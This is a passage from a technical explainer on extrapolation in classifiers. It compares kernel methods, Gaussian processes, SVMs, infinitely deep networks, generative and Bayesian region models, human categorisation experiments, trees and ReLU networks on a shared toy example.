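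Fitting reduces the total weight of a group whose examples are close together. Suppose six examples share the label A, the kernel value between any two of them is 0.9, and no other examples are close enough to matter. Each gets a coefficient of 1/(1 + 5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18, for a total of 1.09. In a smoother, each would have a coefficient of 1, for a total of 6. Three well-separated examples of B would have a fitted total close to 3, so the smaller but more spread-out group could have more influence far away.

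A coefficient can have the opposite sign to its example's label. Consider three examples on a line, with A at 0, A at 1 and B at 2. With a Gaussian kernel wide enough that neighbouring examples have a kernel value of 0.9, the coefficients are about −22, 46 and −28. The kernel machine fits all three labels exactly, but it labels every point more than about 0.7 units to the left of 0 as B, even though the nearest example is an A and most of the examples are A's. This happens because the fitted curve peaks between the two A's and continues to fall to the left of 0.

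So the limits that smoothers approach far from the training data don't apply here unchanged. With a Gaussian kernel, one example still dominates the sum far away, but the label depends on the sign of that example's coefficient.

### Returning to a prior mean or an offset

A kernel machine doesn't divide by the total weight, so its output shrinks toward zero as the kernel values shrink. In a Gaussian process, this shrinkage reflects uncertainty. The unknown function is modeled as a random draw from a distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the function's value at each point has a prior mean and a prior variance, and the kernel sets how strongly the values at two points vary together.

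*Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the updated mean for a prior mean of zero. In the notation used here it is

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ y

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between the query and the examples, C holds the kernel values between the examples plus an allowance for noise, and y lists the labels. The updated mean is a kernel machine with coefficients C⁻¹y. The updated variance is the prior variance minus k(x)ᵀC⁻¹k(x), which measures how much the examples reduce the uncertainty at x. Far from all the examples, every entry of k(x) tends to zero, so the mean and variance return to their prior values. For a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 2, the kernel value between q and (−1, 10) is about 4 in 100 million.

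*Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) shows that if the kernel decays to zero with distance, the training data's contribution disappears far from the data for any fixed coefficients. An algorithm that only approximates the right coefficients therefore still returns to the same prior as the exact solution. This result doesn't extend to kernels that grow with distance, such as those based on the dot product.

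A prior mean of zero favours neither label, but setting it to the average label, 1/3, would in effect apply the majority vote to every remote point. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes a model that divides the input space into regions. Well inside the data, the model predicts the average of the region's examples. As the query leaves the data, the prediction gradually shifts toward that of a Gaussian process and then toward the prior mean, while the variance increases.

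A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin. A kernel lets it draw a curved boundary, and its output is then a kernel sum plus a constant offset b. With a Gaussian kernel, the sum approaches zero far from the training data, leaving only b. *Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) proves that the region with a positive label is bounded if and only if b is negative. If b is positive, every point far enough from the training data gets the positive label.

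When the kernel is very narrow, say with a bandwidth of 0.2, the nine examples barely affect one another. To give each example an output equal to its label, the machine must assign it a signed coefficient of yᵢ − b. The standard method also requires these coefficients to add up to zero, so b must equal the average label, 1/3. The machine therefore labels q as A because A has more examples. A smoother with the same kernel labels q as B because of the nearest example, at least in exact arithmetic. A Gaussian process with a prior mean of zero outputs almost exactly zero at q.

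That output is slightly negative, however, because the coefficient of (−1, 10) is close to −1, so its sign still gives the label B. The same applies to support vector machines without an offset. Such an output is useless as a predicted quantity or a level of confidence, but its sign, which is all that a label requires, still depends on the training examples.

### Infinitely wide and deep networks

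The distinction between size and sign is central to a result about neural networks. A network computes its output in layers of units. Each unit adds up weighted outputs from the previous layer and applies an activation function φ to the sum. In a ReLU network, φ(z) = max(0, z). A network's width is the number of units per layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

As a neural network's width approaches infinity, training it becomes equivalent, under certain conditions, to using a kernel machine. The machine's kernel, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the network's outputs at two inputs respond to small changes in its weights. In *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2023) studied this kernel machine as the depth also approaches infinity. They showed that the signs of the outputs can still classify well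 when the outputs themselves tend to zero almost everywhere. Earlier work had dismissed many such networks because their outputs tend to zero.

The type of classifier depends on two averages, taken over a random z from the standard bell-curve distribution. One is the mean of the activation function, A = E[φ(z)], and the other is the mean of its slope, A′ = E[φ′(z)]. (This A has nothing to do with the label A.)

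| E[φ(z)] | E[φ′(z)] | Classifier at infinite depth | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Nearest neighbour | (z² − 1)/√2 |
| Zero | Not zero | Singular kernel | Sine, tanh, certain cubic polynomials |
| Not zero | Any value | Majority vote | ReLU, sigmoid, swish |

A singular-kernel classifier is essentially a power-law smoother, with weights that grow without limit as the query approaches an example. Radhakrishnan and colleagues have no general proof for the majority-vote row when E[φ(z)] isn't zero and the mean squared slope is exactly 1, but every such function analysed so far, including ReLU, gives the majority vote.

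With the activation function (z² − 1)/√2, each layer squares the cosine of the angle between two inputs. If the query has a cosine of 0.9 with its nearest example and 0.8 with another, then after five layers the nearest example's kernel value is 43 times as large as the other's, and the ratio keeps growing with depth. Adding layers therefore has the same effect as narrowing a Gaussian kernel until only the nearest example influences the classification.

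As a ReLU network gets deeper, the examples come to have equal influence on the label of a new input. After division by the number of layers, the kernel value between any two different inputs tends to 1/4, while the value between an input and itself tends to 1. With these values, the kernel machine's output for every new input is the sum of the labels divided by n + 3, where n is the number of examples. If six examples are labeled A (+1) and three are labeled B (−1), the output is 3/12, so every new input is labeled A.

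The power law results from two effects. In each layer, the difference between two very similar inputs grows by some factor, until little similarity remains. Each later layer then shrinks that similarity by a second factor. Inputs that start closer together begin this decline later and so end with a larger kernel value. For a cubic polynomial that Radhakrishnan and colleagues designed for two-dimensional data, the factors are 2 and 1/2. Halving the squared distance between two inputs delays the decline by one layer and so doubles the kernel value. The weights are therefore proportional to 1/d², where d is the distance. In two dimensions, this is the exponent that makes the error approach the lowest possible as examples accumulate. Sine and tanh have exponents suited to one-dimensional data, such as points on a circle. In higher dimensions their exponents are too low, and the classifiers behave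 more like a majority vote.

These theorems don't cover queries arbitrarily far from the data. They assume that every input lies on the part of a sphere of radius 1 where no coordinate is negative, so no two inputs are more than 1.41 apart. We could put q on this sphere by dividing its coordinates by its length, but the point (50, 200) would then become the same input as q, and we would lose the distance from the data. "Majority vote" here means that an infinitely deep ReLU network gives the same label to every new input on the sphere, however close it is to an example of the other label.

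The networks also have no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input). With suitable bias terms, tanh gives a majority vote instead of a singular kernel. An ordinary ReLU network has finite width and depth and usually has bias terms, so the result doesn't imply that such a network follows the majority at q. Some finite networks return to a constant output on unfamiliar inputs, but this limit of infinite depth doesn't explain why.

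A kernel formula exists for finite networks, but its weights needn't fall with distance. In 2020 Pedro Domingos showed that when a model is trained by gradient descent in very small steps, its output equals its initial output plus a contribution from each training example. Each contribution depends on the model's error on that example during training and on a kernel that compares the model's gradients at the example and the query. These gradients describe how the output would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend the formula to common training methods that use random batches of examples, under a smoothness assumption that excludes ReLU networks. They point out that two inputs can be far apart in ordinary distance but close as measured by the kernel.

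In a linear model with an offset, by contrast, the gradient at an input consists of the input's coordinates and a 1, so the kernel between two inputs is their dot product plus 1. The kernel is 196 between q = (5, 20) and (−1, 10), and 11 between q and (2, 0). If the query moves to (50, 200), these values rise to 1,951 and 101. The influence of these examples grows as the query moves away, so the output need not return to an average or a prior mean.

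## Asking which group could have produced the point

A kernel smoother adds up the influence of individual examples. Another way to classify q is to treat each group as a sample from some process and ask which process is more likely to have produced q. A group's spread then matters as well as its position and size, because a process with widely varying outputs is more likely to produce a point far from the rest.

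Hsu and Griffiths (2010), in *Effects of generative and discriminative learning on use of category variability*, call this generative learning. A generative learner estimates p(x | g), the probability density of group g at the point x, and then applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | x) ∝ P(g) p(x | g)

Here P(g) is the group's share of the data. A discriminative learner estimates P(g | x) directly, without modeling how the points arose.

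### One Gaussian for each group

The usual choice for p(x | g) is a Gaussian, or bell curve. The simplest version in the plane is round, with the same variance σ² in every direction. At a distance D from the group's centre, its log density is

log p(x | g) = −log(2πσ²) − D²/(2σ²)

We fit it by putting the centre at the average of the group's examples and setting σ² to half their mean squared distance from that centre.

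| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (1.5, −1) | (−1, 5) |
| Variance σ² | 0.46 | 8.33 |
| Distance from centre to q | 21.3 | 16.2 |
| The same distance in standard deviations | 31.4 | 5.6 |
| Log density at q | −495.5 | −19.6 |

B's score is 476 higher on the log scale. A has twice as many examples, which adds log 2, or about 0.7, to its score. A would need more than 10²⁰⁶ times as many examples as B to make up the difference through numbers alone.

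Most of B's advantage comes from its spread, so it doesn't depend on q being nearer to B. The two fitted Gaussians give A only the inside of a circle with a radius of about 2.5, centred near (1.6, −1.3). Everything outside the circle gets the label B. For example, the point (5, −2) is 3 units from an example of A and 6.3 from the closest example of B, but the odds are about 320 to 1 for B. B therefore has all of the distant plane, compared with 58% under the nearest-neighbour rule. *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization* (Stewart and Chater, 2002) describes the one-dimensional version, where the less variable category lies between two boundary points.

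If we assume both groups have the same variance, the terms that depend on spread cancel. With equal group sizes, the query then gets the label of the nearest centre, and the boundary is the straight line halfway between the two centres. Unequal sizes move this line toward the smaller group without turning it. For the nine examples, the shared variance is 3.08 and the line moves by only a third of a unit. The label at q is still B, because B's centre is closer. But the nearest-centre rule mislabels one training example, (−1, 0), as A, because it is 2.7 from A's centre and 5 from B's. The Gaussians with separate variances label all nine correctly.

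### Widths and tails

Both groups explain q poorly, even though the odds heavily favour B. If B's round Gaussian were correct, it would produce a point as far from its centre as q about once in six million draws. Unless the learner also allows for "none of these", Bayes' rule divides all the probability between A and B, and B gets close to 100% because A fits q far worse.

The result also depends on the assumption that the Gaussians are round. B's examples all have the same horizontal coordinate, −1. If each Gaussian can have a different width along each axis, B's fitted horizontal width is zero, so B can't produce any point off the line x = −1, and q is labelled A. A common remedy is to set a minimum width, perhaps to allow for measurement error. q is then labelled A if the minimum standard deviation is below about 0.23 and B if it is above. We can't tell from the nine examples which side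 of that figure to choose.

The shape of the distribution's tails matters just as much. A Gaussian's density falls extremely fast with distance. A Cauchy distribution looks similar near its centre, but far from the centre its density in the plane falls only as the inverse cube of the distance. At q, the Gaussians give odds of more than 10²⁰⁶ to 1 in favour of B. Replacing them with Cauchy distributions of the same round shapes, centres and widths reduces those odds to less than 5 to 1. With odds this low, the relative sizes of the groups can decide the label. If A had thirty examples in the same six places, q would be labelled A.

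No example lies near q, so the data can't show which tail is right. Two distributions that fit the examples about equally well can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude at q. More data near the groups would give more precise estimates of their centres and widths, but would do little to constrain the density twenty units away.

### Regions of unknown extent

Psychologists have studied a related approach in which a category has definite limits but the learner doesn't know where they are. Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that a learner who meets one example with some consequence, such as a berry that is good to eat, assumes that the consequence holds throughout some region of possible stimuli, called the consequential region. The probability that a new stimulus has the same consequence is the total probability of the candidate regions that contain both it and the example. Fewer regions contain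 both as the two get farther apart, and Shepard showed that the probability falls roughly exponentially with distance under a wide range of assumptions about the sizes of regions. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the idea in 2001 to several examples and to regions of any kind. *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (Poth, 2022) examines their Bayesian model.

Tenenbaum uses healthy levels of cholesterol and insulin as an example. If each has a healthy minimum and maximum, the healthy combinations fill an upright rectangle on a graph of one level against the other. After seeing the levels of a few healthy people, the learner has to guess how far the rectangle extends beyond those points.

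How strongly the examples favour a small region depends on how they were chosen. If they are random draws from the region, a smaller region makes each of them more probable, because it spreads the same total probability over less space. Tenenbaum calls the resulting preference for small regions the size principle. If two intervals both contain the data and one is twice as long as the other, three examples are 2³, or 8, times as probable under the shorter one, and six are 64 times as probable. If someone instead picked the points without regard to the category and then looked up their labels, those labels are equally probable under every region that fits them, so the number of examples doesn't affect the choice between those regions.

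For a single coordinate, the size principle leads to a short formula. Suppose n examples, not all equal, span a range r. The true interval extends an unknown distance a beyond them on one side and b on the other, so its length is r + a + b. If the examples are independent, uniform draws from the interval, their joint density is 1/(r + a + b)ⁿ. For the learner's prior, we treat all positions as equally likely and weight each length in proportion to 1/length, so that every order of magnitude counts equally.

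A query at a distance d beyond the examples is inside the interval if b is at least d. Integrating the weight 1/(r + a + b)ⁿ⁺¹ over all a ≥ 0 and b ≥ d gives a total proportional to 1/(r + d)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by the same total for d = 0, we get the probability that the interval includes the query:

(1 + d/r)^−(n−1)

On the vertical coordinate, B has three examples that span 10 units, and q is 10 units above the highest. The probability that B's interval contains q is (1 + 1)⁻² = 0.25. A has six examples that span 2 units, and q is 20 units above the highest, so A's probability is (1 + 10)⁻⁵, or about 0.000006. These probabilities need not add up to 1, since both intervals or neither could contain q. They also depend on the prior. If it gives all lengths equal weight, the exponent becomes −(n−2), which raises B's probability to 0.5 and A's to about 0.00007.

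A group extends less far beyond its examples when it has more of them within the same range. If B had ten examples between 0 and 10 instead of three, its probability at q would fall from 0.25 to 0.002, because three draws from a region of height 20 could easily all land in its lower half, but ten probably wouldn't. A majority vote would instead favor B, which would then outnumber A by ten to six. Experiments on people have found both effects. More examples usually narrow a category when people learn it alone, but usually extend it when people have to choose between two categories.

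The horizontal coordinate causes the same problem as before. B's examples have no horizontal range, so r = 0 and the formula gives B a probability of zero at q. A's probability is (1 + 3)⁻⁵, or about 0.001. If the categories are rectangles and the learner treats the two coordinates independently, multiplying the probabilities gives 6 in a billion for A and zero for B. A prior that favours regions of some typical width would give B more than zero, but the learner would have to choose that width without any evidence from B's examples.

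A region can include values that aren't next to each other. In an example by Tenenbaum and Griffiths, someone learns that 60 belongs to a set of numbers defined by a mathematical property. 50 is then a better guess for another member than 51 because it shares more such properties with 60, even though 51 is closer. Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed that their Bayesian model unifies two older theories of similarity, one based on distance and one on shared features. Poth argues that the model unifies patterns of generalisation but leaves similarity as varied as before, so it should complement explanations based on similarity, not replace them.

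### Experiments on people

If people classify an object by asking which category could have produced it, they should often assign an object that lies between two categories to the more variable one. Psychologists call this the category variability effect. In the best-known demonstration, by Lance Rips in 1989, people considered an object whose size was halfway between their own estimates of the largest coin and the smallest pizza. Pizzas vary in size much more than coins do, and people judged the object more similar to the coin but more likely to be a pizza.

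This well-known result depends on the procedure. Stewart and Chater report that Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the study in 1994 and found the split between similarity and categorisation only when people had to explain their choices aloud. People also already know a lot about coins and pizzas, such as that a coin has a fixed size. Later experiments mostly used invented categories of simple shapes to avoid the influence of such knowledge.

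Stewart and Chater showed 64 students circles with a dot somewhere on the edge. The dot's position alone determined the category. Each category had eight examples. The standard deviation of the positions was 11 degrees in one category and 28 in the other, and the closest examples of the two categories were 56 degrees apart. The test item was midway between those two examples. Some students saw the examples one at a time, and others saw them all together on a sheet. Half of each group were also told that one category was more spread out, but not which one. The table gives the share of answers that put the test item in the more variable category.

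| | Examples one at a time | Examples all together |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 25% | 51% |
| Hint | 37% | 74% |

So people mostly chose the less variable category under the usual experimental conditions, and reversed their choice when the difference in spread was obvious. Stewart and Chater point out that people could have been comparing distributions in both cases. People who don't notice the difference may assume that both categories have the same spread. A Gaussian model then becomes the nearest-centre rule, which also chooses the less variable category here. The reversal therefore doesn't show that people switched from comparing examples to comparing distributions.

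Hsu and Griffiths changed the task but kept the examples the same. They trained 24 students on vertical lines, described as signs used by two alien tribes. Tribe A's lines were 110 to 150 pixels long and tribe B's were 300 to 600. Twelve students saw an alien from each tribe producing its own signs, and had to say which alien was more likely to have produced a new one. The other twelve saw a translator who reported which tribe each sign belonged to, and had to name the tribe of a new sign. For lines of intermediate length, students who saw the aliens chose B, the more variable tribe, more often than students who saw the translator. The difference was clearest for lines of 216 and 233 pixels, close to the middle of the gap between the tribes' ranges.

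Even in the first condition, the effect was weaker than a Gaussian model predicts. With equal shares for the two tribes, the boundary between the fitted Gaussians is at about 176 pixels, 26 above A's longest line and 124 below B's shortest. Hsu and Griffiths suggest that people may perceive differences between long lines as smaller than they are, or may not assume a Gaussian. The lines were evenly spaced within each tribe, so a Gaussian fit them poorly. Some students may also have ignored the story about the aliens.

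Results from other laboratories, reviewed in *Modeling the Category Variability Effect in an Exemplar-Similarity Framework* (Seitz, Jarecki and Rieskamp, 2023), vary just as much. In 2001 Andrew Cohen, Robert Nosofsky and Safa Zaki found that people chose the more variable category 63% of the time for objects with two features, but only 30% to 47% of the time for objects with one. Two later studies, from 2012 and 2021, suggest that about three quarters of people favor the more variable category, unless the difference in spread is hard to notice. In a 2014 experiment with sounds, about 28% of people consistently chose the more variable category and another 28% the less variable one. The remaining answers depended on the sound that came just before.

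Seitz and colleagues then ran their own test with 43 people. The objects were circles of different sizes, each with a line at some angle. The two categories had the same average size and angle, so the less variable one sat in the middle of the other. Participants first had to reach 90% accuracy on the training objects. They put the test objects, which lay between the inner and outer examples, in the less variable category 71% of the time. Seitz and colleagues suggest that this category may have seemed more coherent, leading people to treat the task as deciding whether each object belonged to it.

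### What exemplar models can explain

The main alternative to modelling each group is the exemplar model, which assumes that people remember individual examples and add up a new object's similarity to those in each category. The standard version, Nosofsky's generalized context model, is a kernel smoother with exponential or Gaussian weights. At the midpoint of a gap, it usually favours the less variable category, because that category's examples are packed near its edge while many of the other category's are far away. It therefore fits most of the answers from students who saw Stewart and Chater's examples one at a time.

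An exemplar model, which compares a new item with individual remembered examples, can also account for some results that look like evidence against it. In 1984 Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak found that people sometimes put a checkerboard pattern in a more variable category even when it was closer to the average of a less variable one. Stewart and Chater note that the more variable category is also more likely to have an individual example near the new pattern. In *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen reinterpret a wide range of findings using a single exemplar model by letting similarity change with context. That flexibility makes the model harder to refute, because a suitable change in similarity can reproduce many patterns of answers.

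Seitz and colleagues made one such change explicit in a modified exemplar model that measures distance relative to each category's spread, so a gap of a given size counts for less if the category varies a lot. This model predicts the variability effect. It described 7 of the 43 participants best, while the ordinary model described 27 best. Random guessing best described two of the other nine, and no model was clearly best for the remaining seven. Even the seven participants whom the modified model described best chose the more variable category only 55% of the time. A learner who remembers examples can therefore also use a category's spread, but few people in this experiment did.

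Two further experiments by Stewart and Chater are difficult for both approaches to explain. In the first, Stewart and Chater taught 32 students categories of rectangles or ellipses, then increased the difference in spread between the categories while keeping the test items equally far from the nearest examples. The Gaussian model predicts that students will choose the more variable category more often after this change, and the exemplar model predicts slightly less often. The average did not change, but the answers of 13 students changed significantly, seven in one direction and six in the other. In the second experiment, with new students, only the farthest examples of the more variable category were moved even farther out. Both models predict almost no effect, the exemplar model because those examples were already too distant to matter, and the Gaussian model because the category's centre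 moves away as its variance grows. Yet 19 of the 32 students changed their answers significantly, and 15 of those 19 chose the more variable category less often.

People can also prefer a category whose examples are farther away. Conaway and Kurtz (2016), in *Similar to the category, but not the exemplars*, used squares that varied in size and shade, which can be plotted with size on one axis and shade on the other. One category occupied two opposite corners of the plot, the other a third corner, and the fourth was empty. Items in the empty corner were nearer to the two-corner category. Even so, 9 of 30 people put most of them in the one-corner category, as did 8 of 30 and 14 of 31 in two repeat experiments. In the last of these, only 2 of the 14 rated the items as more similar to the category they had chosen.

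Conaway and Kurtz explain this with a neural network that learns to reconstruct the members of each category, then chooses the category that reconstructs a new item better. For example, it can learn that the squares in the one-corner category get lighter as they get smaller, and extend that pattern across the plane to the empty corner. This is close to testing which category could have produced the item, although the network has no explicit probability distribution. Verbal rules may also explain the result. In later replications, a model in which some people follow rules and others rely on remembered examples fitted the answers considerably better than the reconstruction network. *Do People Know More Than Exemplar Models Would Predict?* reports another challenge to exemplar models, using categories shaped like two concentric circles. When test items were matched for similarity to the examples,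 people's answers showed signs that they had learned the overall shape of a category.

Most of these experiments tested items between two categories, whereas q lies beyond both. One of Conaway and Kurtz's repeat experiments came closer to q's situation because it included three regions with sizes or shades well outside the training range. In those regions, the people who had disagreed about the empty corner gave similar answers, mostly choosing the category with the nearest examples.

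## Extending the decision boundary in linear classifiers, trees and neural networks

Training examples constrain a discriminative learner's decision boundary only near those examples. Farther away, the classifier's mathematical form determines where the boundary goes and how confident the predictions are on each side.

### A straight boundary

A linear classifier computes the output

f(x) = w · x + b

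and assigns the label A if the output is positive and B if it is negative. For the nine examples, the widest-margin line has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the output is simply the query's first coordinate. At q it is 5, which gives the label A. The second coordinate has no effect, and a query at (5, 2,000) would get the same output.

This line depends only on the closest examples, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so group size doesn't affect it. Some other ways of training a linear classifier do let unequal groups move the boundary. The positions of the closest examples can matter a great deal. If (−1, 0) were at (−3, 0) instead, the widest-margin line would lean to the right and cross the height of q at a first coordinate of 7. This 2-unit move would put q, which is 21 units away, on B's side and change its label.

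Many linear classifiers also turn the output into a probability. The usual formula for the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

With the widest-margin line, the probability is 73% at (1, 0) and 99.3% at q. At (50, 200) it differs from 100% by less than one part in 10²¹. The formula depends on the query's distance from the boundary, not on its distance from the examples. If a query moves straight up from q, it gets farther from the data, but its probability stays at 99.3% because it remains 5 units from the boundary.

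Near the data, it makes sense for confidence to grow with distance from the boundary, because points deeper on A's side are usually more likely to belong to A. The formula is exactly right if the groups are two Gaussians with the same spread. Far from the data, though, it has the same weakness as Bayes' rule without a "none of these" option.

### The outermost leaf of a tree

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests that each compare one coordinate with a threshold. A leaf is the region of inputs that follow the same path through the tests, and every input in a leaf gets the same answer. According to *Decision Trees*, in the guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, the usual algorithm chooses each test by trying every threshold halfway between two neighbouring values of a coordinate and keeping the one that best separates the labels.

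A threshold of 0 on the first coordinate completely separates the labels of the nine examples, so the tree needs only one test. Its right-hand leaf contains all six examples of A and extends forever upward, downward and to the right. The tree calculates a label's probability as its share of the training examples in the leaf, so it gives A a probability of 100% at (1, 0), at q and at (50, 200). Moving (−1, 0) to (−3, 0) doesn't change the threshold, since the other two examples of B still have a first coordinate of −1. After this move, the tree would still label q as A, while the widest-margin line would label it as B.

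The balance of groups in a leaf can affect its prediction. If a tree stops splitting early and leaves eight A's and two B's in an outer leaf, it predicts A with 80% probability for every point in that leaf, however far the point is from the training data.

The constant answer is easier to notice when a tree predicts a quantity. In *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) trained boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, on the monthly spending of 5,658 business customers. They then used the model to forecast the total for all customers, which was about eight times the largest value in the training data. A single tree can only output an average of training values, so it can't exceed the largest one, and its forecast of this total would be at least 87.5% too low. The boosted trees' forecasts were even lower, 30 to 50 times too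 small, because even the outermost leaves average over many smaller values.

In principle, a sum of trees could predict a value above the largest in the training data, but none of the 48 fitted models that Islam and Mohammed checked did. Putting every series on a common scale before training prevented the collapse by bringing the total back into the range of the training data. A similar failure would be harder to notice in classification, because A is a valid answer at any distance from the training data.

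### ReLU networks as affine pieces

A hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, z), so it is off where z is negative and on where z is positive. Wherever no unit switches on or off, the network is an affine function, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions with flat walls. The outermost regions have no outer wall, so the affine function in each continues forever.

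The widest-margin rule is itself a small network of this kind. For a query (x, y), its output is x, which equals max(0, x) − max(0, −x) and so takes two hidden units. Suppose we add a third hidden unit, max(0, y − 12), and subtract it, so that the new output is x − max(0, y − 12). The table shows the outputs of both networks along the ray from the origin through q.

| Query | Two hidden units | Three hidden units |
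|---|---|---|
| (2, 8) | A, 88% | A, 88% |
| (3, 12) | A, 95% | A, 95% |
| (4, 16) | A, 98% | Undecided, 50% |
| q = (5, 20) | A, 99.3% | B, 95% |
| (10, 40) | A, 99.995% | B, 99.999998% |

The two networks have identical outputs at all nine examples because every example has a height of 10 or less, where the third unit is off. For the same reason, gradient descent on these examples would never adjust that unit. The unit takes effect beyond the data, at a height that depends only on its initial settings, and reverses the label at q.

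### Scaling an input until the confidence approaches 100%

In the table, confidence approaches 100% under both networks, but for different labels. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that this growth in confidence is typical. Their theorem covers ReLU classifiers that compute one output f_k for each class k and convert the outputs into confidences with the softmax function, exp(f_k)/Σ exp(f_r). If no two classes have affine functions with the same weights in any region, then for almost every input x there is a class whose confidence at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

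The proof first follows a ray outward from the origin. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves one can't re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions. The ray must therefore stay in one region from some point on. With two classes, the difference between their outputs in that region is

f_A(αx) − f_B(αx) = α(v_A − v_B) · x + (a_A − a_B)

where v_A and v_B are the classes' weights and a_A and a_B are their constants. Unless (v_A − v_B) · x happens to be zero, the first term grows without limit, and the confidence of one class approaches 100%. The sign of that term determines which class it is. For the network with three units, the difference in the outermost region is x − y + 12, which falls by 3 for every unit that x increases along the ray through q.

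The words "almost every" exclude rays such as the diagonal, where x and y are equal and the difference stays at 12. The condition on the weights excludes networks whose output becomes flat. If we subtracted max(0, x − 3) instead of max(0, y − 12), the output would be 3 and the confidence in A would be 95% for every x above 3. Hein and colleagues consider such a flat region hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant anyway. Dividing all the outputs by a fixed number, a common remedy for overconfidence, only delays the rise in confidence. Hein and colleagues also prove that the confidence of a sum of Gaussian kernels instead approaches an equal share for every class as the query moves away from the data.

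To measure how much scaling real networks require, they also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images, because their pixel values exceeded the permitted maximum.

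### How soon the output becomes linear

A ReLU network has a finite number of regions, so it eventually becomes affine along a ray, though possibly only very far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a rate at which this happens for networks with one hidden layer, which they call two-layer networks, trained with squared error in the kernel regime. This regime assumes infinite width, random starting weights of a particular scale and infinitely small learning steps, and in it the neural tangent kernel describes training.

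Take a point tv at a distance t in the direction v, and move it outward by a further h. As t grows,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the two sides shrinks at a rate of O(1/t), so doubling the distance roughly halves the limit on how much the slope can still differ from β. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the output became nearly straight almost as soon as the query left the training range. A straight line always explained more than 99% of the variation in the output along a direction.

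An affine function changes sign at most once along a ray. Once a ReLU network's output becomes affine along a ray, the label can therefore change at most once more, as it does at (4, 16) in the table. This behaviour far from the data is simple, but it may be wrong. The networks that Xu and colleagues trained failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, none of which is affine along rays.

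ReLU networks can extrapolate a linear function if the training examples cover enough directions. In the kernel regime, four examples at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are enough for a linear function of two coordinates that is zero at the origin. A linear model would need only two, but a ReLU network can have different slopes in opposite directions, so it needs examples on both sides of the origin. For randomly drawn examples, a theorem shows that the network approaches the true linear function everywhere as examples accumulate, provided that the possible training inputs include a connected set that crosses every direction from the origin.

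The nine examples fall far short of this. Every A has a second coordinate of zero or less, and every B has a negative first coordinate, so no example has two positive coordinates, as q does. Xu and colleagues compare such gaps to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. When some combinations are missing, a network may extrapolate wrongly even if the true function is linear.

### Other activation functions and layer normalization

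If ReLU networks keep growing because their units do, networks of units with limited output should level off. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared three activation functions by training networks on x² between −3 and 3. The ReLU network continued in a straight line beyond 3, with a slope of about 6. A sigmoid's output stays between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid network levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Neither value has any special meaning for x², which is 9 at the edge of the data and continues to rise.

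Of 15 networks trained to fit x² using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, 14 grew on both sides. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and approaches zero in the other, but a network that fits x² usually contains units that grow in each direction. At 200 and −200, one of these networks gave outputs of about 1,100 and 1,180, where the correct value is 40,000.

Levelling off can also be the larger mistake in practice. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) trained small networks on the first two years of soil settlement under a load. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units predicted that the soil had almost stopped sinking, and their estimates for year ten were 39% too low. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate best when the activation function resembles the target, such as tanh units for a tanh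 curve. Choosing such a function requires knowing the shape of the target.

Layer normalization can also limit a network's output. It subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling a very large input roughly doubles every value in the layer, and the division cancels the change. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for any training set, one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the trained output, averaged over random starting weights, within a finite limit at any distance from the data. They also show that without this step, the average output grows without limit for some training sets.

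The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalization can have other weights that fit the data equally well but produce arbitrarily large outputs. Gradient descent from a random start does not reach those weights in the limit of infinite width.

In one experiment with finite networks, the task was to predict a structural measurement of proteins. The models were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. Networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variation among the larger proteins, compared with 31% for a network without it and 27% for boosted trees. All the methods explained about 60% for proteins in the original size range. Boosted trees also have bounded outputs but did worst, so bounded outputs alone don't explain the advantage of layer normalization.

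A classifier with bounded outputs can't reach 100% confidence, and Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't piecewise affine. Its confidence could still settle at 99.9% for the wrong label. Ziomek and colleagues note that a stable prediction isn't necessarily correct, and that continuing a trend would be better for some data.

### When extrapolation is accurate

Rocha and colleagues give two conditions under which a ReLU network can be right at any distance from its training data. The true function must consist of affine pieces, and every bend in it must lie within the range of the training data. A network trained on the function |x| on both sides of zero meets both conditions and extrapolates with almost no error. A function with 50 zigzags also consists of affine pieces, but a network trained on only three of them can't infer where the other 47 are. Similarly, if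 the true boundary between A and B bends at a height of 12, a network can't infer that from the nine examples, because the highest is at 10.

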